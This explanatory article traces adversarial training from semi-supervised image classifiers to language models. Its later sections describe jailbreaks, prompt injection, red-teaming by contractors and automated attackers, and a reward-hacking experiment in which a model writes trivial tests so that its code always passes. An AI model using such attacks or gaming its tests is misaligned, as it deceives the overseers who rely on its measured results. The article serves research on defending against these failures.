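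With 100 labelled MNIST digits, the classifier averaged 93 mistakes on 10,000 test digits. With only 20 labels, it averaged 1,677. Goodfellow told Fridman that classifiers had previously needed about 60,000 labels to get below 1% error. He also said he could not claim credit for this part of the paper.

The best classifiers did not come from the best generators. For classification, Salimans and colleagues used feature matching, which trains the generator so that the average features of its samples, as measured inside the discriminator, match those of real images. Goodfellow's friends had also planned to match statistics of real images when they described their project at the party in 2014, but in feature matching the discriminator learns which statistics to compare. The digits this method produced were easy to recognise as fake. Another method let the discriminator compare the samples in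 a batch, so that it could detect when they were nearly identical. Online annotators could tell those digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, about as well as by guessing. Yet this method did not produce a good classifier, and the researchers wrote that they did not fully understand why.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, started from adversarial examples instead. Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct label, because it looks for the change that raises the loss. Virtual adversarial training, or VAT, uses the network's current prediction in place of the label. For an image $x$, it looks for the small change that alters the prediction most:

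$$r^* = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(y\,|\,x+r)\big)$$

Training then penalises the difference between the predictions for $x$ and $x+r^*$. In an example from Goodfellow's slides, a network predicts that an unlabelled picture is probably a bird and maybe a plane. VAT alters the picture to change that prediction, then trains the network to give the original prediction for the altered picture. The penalty has nearly the same form as the second term of the loss in TRADES, a later method designed for security.

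A single gradient at $x$ cannot find $r^*$. The difference between the predictions is at its minimum, zero, when $r$ is zero, so its slope there is also zero. VAT therefore first moves the image slightly in a random direction and computes the gradient at that point. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the curvature of the KL divergence is nine times as large for the first as for the second. A random direction of (0.6, 0.8) gives a gradient proportional to (5.4, 0.8). Scaled to length 1, this is (0.99, 0.15), which is close to the most sensitive direction, (1, 0). Miyato and colleagues found that one such step was enough.

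They compared VAT with the published results of the GAN classifier. For the two sets of colour images (SVHN contains photographs of house numbers), they used practically the same classifier network as Salimans's group. Random perturbation training is VAT with the gradient step left out. The table gives the error rates:

| Data set | Labels | GAN classifier | Random perturbation training | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
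| MNIST | 100 | 0.93% | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.11% | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.63% | 18.56% | 14.87% |

The GAN was slightly better on MNIST, but VAT was clearly better on CIFAR-10 and somewhat better on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, random perturbations did about as well as the GAN, so VAT's advantage comes from choosing the harmful direction. VAT also helped when every MNIST digit had a label. Its error was 0.64%, compared with 0.71% for the better of two versions of ordinary adversarial training.

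Goodfellow did not help invent VAT, and his slides mark the original 2015 paper as "not my own work", but he did co-write *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) with Takeru Miyato and Andrew Dai. Words cannot be changed slightly the way pixels can, so they perturbed the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. Combined with pretraining on unlabelled text, this gave the best results at the time on several tasks, including judging whether a review is positive.

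Goodfellow returned to images with Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They suspected that earlier papers had exaggerated the benefit of unlabelled data by comparing new methods with badly tuned classifiers. They reimplemented five methods on the same network and ran 1,000 trials to find good settings for each, and did the same for a classifier trained only on labelled data.

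| Method | CIFAR-10 error (4,000 labels) | SVHN error (1,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 13.13% | 5.35% |

Mean Teacher trains a network to agree with an average of its own earlier versions, and entropy minimisation rewards confident predictions on unlabelled images. VAT performed best, especially when combined with entropy minimisation. Oliver and colleagues did not retest the GAN classifier, because they limited the study to methods that only add a term to the loss. The best direct comparison is therefore still the one by Miyato and colleagues, who had an interest in the result.

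Other approaches needed no unlabelled images. A network trained first on small ImageNet pictures and then on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images had an error of 12.09%, lower than VAT's. Part of this advantage came from classes that the two data sets share. Without those classes, the error was 12.91%, about the same as for the best version of VAT.

MixMatch, the next paper Goodfellow co-wrote on the subject, appeared in 2019. It trains on blends of images and averages the network's predictions over ordinary distortions such as flips and crops, without a generator or adversarial perturbations. It reached about 11% error on CIFAR-10 with only 250 labels.

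## How is adversarial training used on language models?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train these models on hostile prompts, much as Goodfellow trained classifiers on altered images. Some also train them against a second model that learns at the same time, as in a GAN. Both methods have to be adapted for text, because a token can't be altered by a tiny amount and gradients can't pass through the step that chooses a token.

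### Why text is harder than images

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel can change from 0.50 to 0.51. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and backpropagation can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers. But following that gradient leads to a point between tokens, which an attacker can't type because it doesn't correspond to any token. Attackers can instead use the gradient to choose which whole tokens to swap, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, described this search as extremely inefficient and close to random.

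There is no agreed perturbation budget for language models either. An attack on an image classifier has to leave a picture of a cat looking like a cat, because "dog" would be the correct answer if the picture now showed a dog. Limiting the change to each pixel roughly ensures this. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a bomb. That output is wrong whatever the prompt looks like, so the attacker can use role play, a very long conversation or a string of nonsense.

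Rando and colleagues argued that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones, and warned that another decade of work might bring little progress. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model to judge the output. That judge makes mistakes, and attackers can fool it. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can score almost perfectly and still let through the harmful outputs that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so a test also has to measure helpfulness. Companies change their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

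One reply is that the field has moved from toy problems to real security, as Goodfellow and Justin Gilmer had asked it to in 2018. Rando and colleagues accept that showing real weaknesses is worthwhile, but for scientific understanding they want narrower problems that researchers can measure, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix.

### Training on failures that people find

If no formula describes the attack, people can search for failures by hand. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tried this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). One language model continued short stories by a sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters filtered out sentences in which a character was injured. The researchers wanted the classifier to almost never miss an injury.

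The group attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier accepted. GPT-3 then paraphrased these passages. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential tokens and suggested replacements. The tool identified these tokens by the size of the gradient with respect to each token's embedding, so the contractors chose which words to change using the same kind of input gradient as FGSM.

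| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Attacking the classifier took about twice as long after the training, but 26 minutes is not long for a determined attacker. The training brought no measurable gain on ordinary passages. Every version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries, in large part because of a very strict threshold that also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. The contractors' later examples were mostly borderline, such as a sentence that only implied a death. The researchers found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves, so the training had not covered the worst cases.

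### Perturbing the activations

Another approach perturbs the numbers inside the network instead of the tokens. In 2016, Goodfellow helped improve text classifiers by perturbing word embeddings. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) instead perturbed the activations deeper in the network, which pass from layer to layer. The idea predates its use on language models, since Szegedy's group got its best results in 2013 by perturbing hidden layers.

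Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a particular goal. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. Let $f$ be the part of the model before the attacked layer and $g$ the part after it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes the game as

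$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2<\varepsilon}\; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big) - L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Suppose the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.01. With the usual logarithmic loss, the loss on the refusal minus the loss on the harmful answer is 0.11 − 4.61 = −4.50. If a change $\delta$ to the activations shifts the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6, the difference rises to 1.61 − 0.51 = 1.10. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses even with $\delta$ in place. Activations vary continuously, so PGD can be used here too. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* used 16 PGD steps with a budget of 6.

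Sheshadri and colleagues combined attacks on the embeddings with attacks on four deeper layers. For Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, these shares of attacks succeeded:

| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Another model rewriting the prompt | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
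| Gradient-guided token search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| The same search with many example dialogues | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

None of these attacks changes activations directly, so the results show that the protection carried over to real prompts. On an older Llama model, the method matched or outperformed training on real token attacks by nearly every measure, using less than 1/700 of the computation. But a limit of 6 on changes to activations corresponds to no known set of prompts, so resisting changes within that limit doesn't guarantee that the model will resist the prompts an attacker can type.

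Researchers dispute how much the method reduces helpfulness. Sheshadri's Llama 3 model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1, and its compliance with another set of harmless requests fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. A Qwen model's compliance fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. They were promoting a rival method and may have tuned this one less carefully, but a drop as large as Llama 3.1's suggests that the settings matter a great deal.

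Work in 2026 has tried to make latent training more efficient and broader. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) computes the attack on a reduced copy of the model. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) uses 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mentions a harm, in the hope that a model with a steadier character will also resist harmful requests. Earlier methods used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 harmless ones. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) also trains on personality traits and traces latent training back to Goodfellow's 2014 method.

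### A discriminator for text

For GANs, the problem with discrete text is in the generator's output. A language model computes a probability for every possible token, and the program then draws one at random. If the probability of "cat" moves from 0.60 to 0.61, the program will usually draw the same word as before, and the discriminator will receive the same text. Backpropagation therefore can't pass a gradient from the discriminator to the generator.

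Reinforcement learning gets round this by treating the discriminator's score $D(y)$ for a finished reply $y$ as a reward. If $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[D(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[D(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side needs the gradient of the model's own probabilities, which exists, and the value of the score, but not the score's gradient. Suppose the model writes reply A or reply B, each half the time, and the scores are 1 and 0. The average score is 0.5. Training makes A more likely because A earned a reward, and when A's probability reaches 0.6, the average score is also 0.6. The generator gets less information than in an image GAN, where the discriminator's gradient indicates how to change every pixel. Here it gets only one number for a whole reply, without the input gradient that GANs share with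 attacks on classifiers.

Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used this method to train small "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat when only its text was available. They called it generative adversarial distillation. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output for the score, and its loss for a teacher reply $y_t$ and a student reply $G(x)$ is

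$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_t)-D(G(x))\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability. This compares a real item with a generated one, as the relativistic loss in R3GAN does. Both models first train for one pass through the data on the teacher's replies, because otherwise the discriminator can tell the two apart too easily. After that they train in alternation.

GPT-4o graded the results on held-out chat prompts, where the teacher itself scored 51.7:

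| Student (Qwen2.5) | Before training | Plain imitation | With a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The gains are consistent but small, and the fact that a student outscored its teacher suggests that the measure is rough. Human judges also preferred the new models in most comparisons. In a toy experiment, the student trained with a discriminator concentrated on a few of the teacher's common outputs, while plain imitation spread over all of them. This narrowness was a fault in image GANs, but Ye and colleagues consider it an advantage here because a small model cannot reproduce everything its teacher does. Even so, *SODA* (2026) says plain imitation is still the dominant method because it is simple and stable.

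### Attackers and defenders that learn together

Safety training can also use two learning players. Liu and colleagues had one language model play both. The attacker rewrites a request to make it more likely to get past the defences, and the defender answers without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A separate judge model decides who won. Half the requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing those, so it cannot win by refusing everything.

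They proved that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer with a negative score, the attacker would use it. The defender could then do better by refusing, which scores zero in the proof, so the position would not be an equilibrium. The proof is sound, but "safe" means safe according to the judge, and nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.

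Liu and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on a set of disguised harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 74.2% of the time on the original model, 50.5% after training on a fixed set of attacks, and 37.2% after self-play, in which the attacker changed during training.

An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play, where the defender also trains, no tactic exceeded 30%. The fixed-defender attacker's repetition resembles mode collapse in a GAN. The attacker is rewarded only for success, so it repeats whatever works until the defender learns to resist it.

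OpenAI found the same problem at a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while doing a task, such as a web page. With one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied. The training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. In a controlled comparison, defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

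The company then added the attacker's prompts to the training of GPT-5.6. On one difficult family of attacks, that model resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. In scenarios kept out of training, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. But GPT-5.6 had trained on this attacker's prompts, and the history of image defences suggests that a new attacker might do better. GPT-5.6 also resisted almost all of a set of human attacks, but those were old and nobody had adapted them to it.

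GPT-Red also found more working attacks than human experts had in the same scenarios, although Rando's group had written that people still beat automated methods. The two findings are compatible. A program can often check whether an injection succeeded, for example by looking for a leaked password, which gives the attacker a reliable reward. It is harder to check whether a jailbreak has produced a "harmful" answer, and Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks.

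These games remain hard to keep balanced. *DACE* (2026) identifies two failures that reinforce each other. The attacker narrows to a few strategies, and the defender loses its resistance to the others. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains models that use tools, the final attacker succeeded 92.59% of the time against the original defender and 49.82% against the final one.

### Is a reward model a discriminator?

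Most chat models learn partly from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The chat model then learns to write answers that score highly. A reward model usually learns from the same kind of pairwise loss as the discriminator of Ye and colleagues, with the preferred answer in place of the teacher's. The main difference in training is that developers usually freeze the reward model before training the chat model against it, whereas a GAN's discriminator keeps learning.

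If the grader is frozen, the language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people to supply the "true" score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained a language model against those smaller models. The language model's true score first rose and then fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising.

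They also tested a simpler method, best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, the true score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ as an illustration. The best true score is 1.25, at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000 gives only 1.16. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true score that training could reach. A penalty for moving away from the original model did no more than stop training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

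Gao and colleagues grouped discriminators with reward models as fixed, learned stand-ins for a goal, and the distillation experiment supports the comparison. When Ye's group froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens that were nothing like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the discriminator's reward also depends on which student replies it has trained on, and its method keeps some comparisons in use for longer to steady that reward.

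An answer that a reward model overrates is like an adversarial example in that both depend on errors in a fixed network. But random noise almost never produces an adversarial image, while best-of-$n$ finds overrated answers by sampling and choosing, without a gradient. An overrated answer also doesn't have to resemble one that the model grades correctly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in answer quality in methods that train directly on preferences, which have no separate reward model to attack or retrain.

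Retraining a reward model differs from training a GAN's discriminator in the source of the labels. The program that trains a GAN knows which items are real, so it can label them correctly without human judgement. To retrain a reward model, developers need new human judgements, and people can make the same mistake as the model. If they prefer answers that flatter them, the new labels will train the reward model to score flattery highly too. The goals also differ. A GAN's generator is finished when its samples match the data, but developers want a language model's answers to be better than any in the training set, so the reward model should always be able to tell the two apart.

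### Limiting what the model can gain

Goodfellow worked on this problem at DeepMind and co-wrote *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The paper addresses reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action makes a later one score well. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this by crediting each action with the rewards that follow it. *MONA* changes what the model is rewarded for without changing the grader.

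In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they were thorough. Suppose correct tests earn 1 point and passing code earns another. If the code passes thorough tests 60% of the time, the model would average 1.6 points by writing them, but it would get 2 points by writing trivial tests that its code always passes. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

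MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, chooses each action $a$ in a situation $s$ to maximise only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In the example, both kinds of test earn 1 point immediately, so training doesn't favor the trivial ones, even if the overseer never notices the trick. The model trained this way had a lower measured reward than the ordinarily trained model but wrote much better code. If the overseer's estimate depends on what actually happens next, the incentive to write trivial tests returns.

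Unlike retraining a grader or adversarial training, MONA does not need a person or another system to recognise the failure. But it cannot stop a model from exploiting the grader within a single answer, for example through flattery, so Farquhar and colleagues recommended combining it with better oversight. MONA may also prevent a model from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand. The researchers meant it for future models with strongly superhuman abilities and did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.
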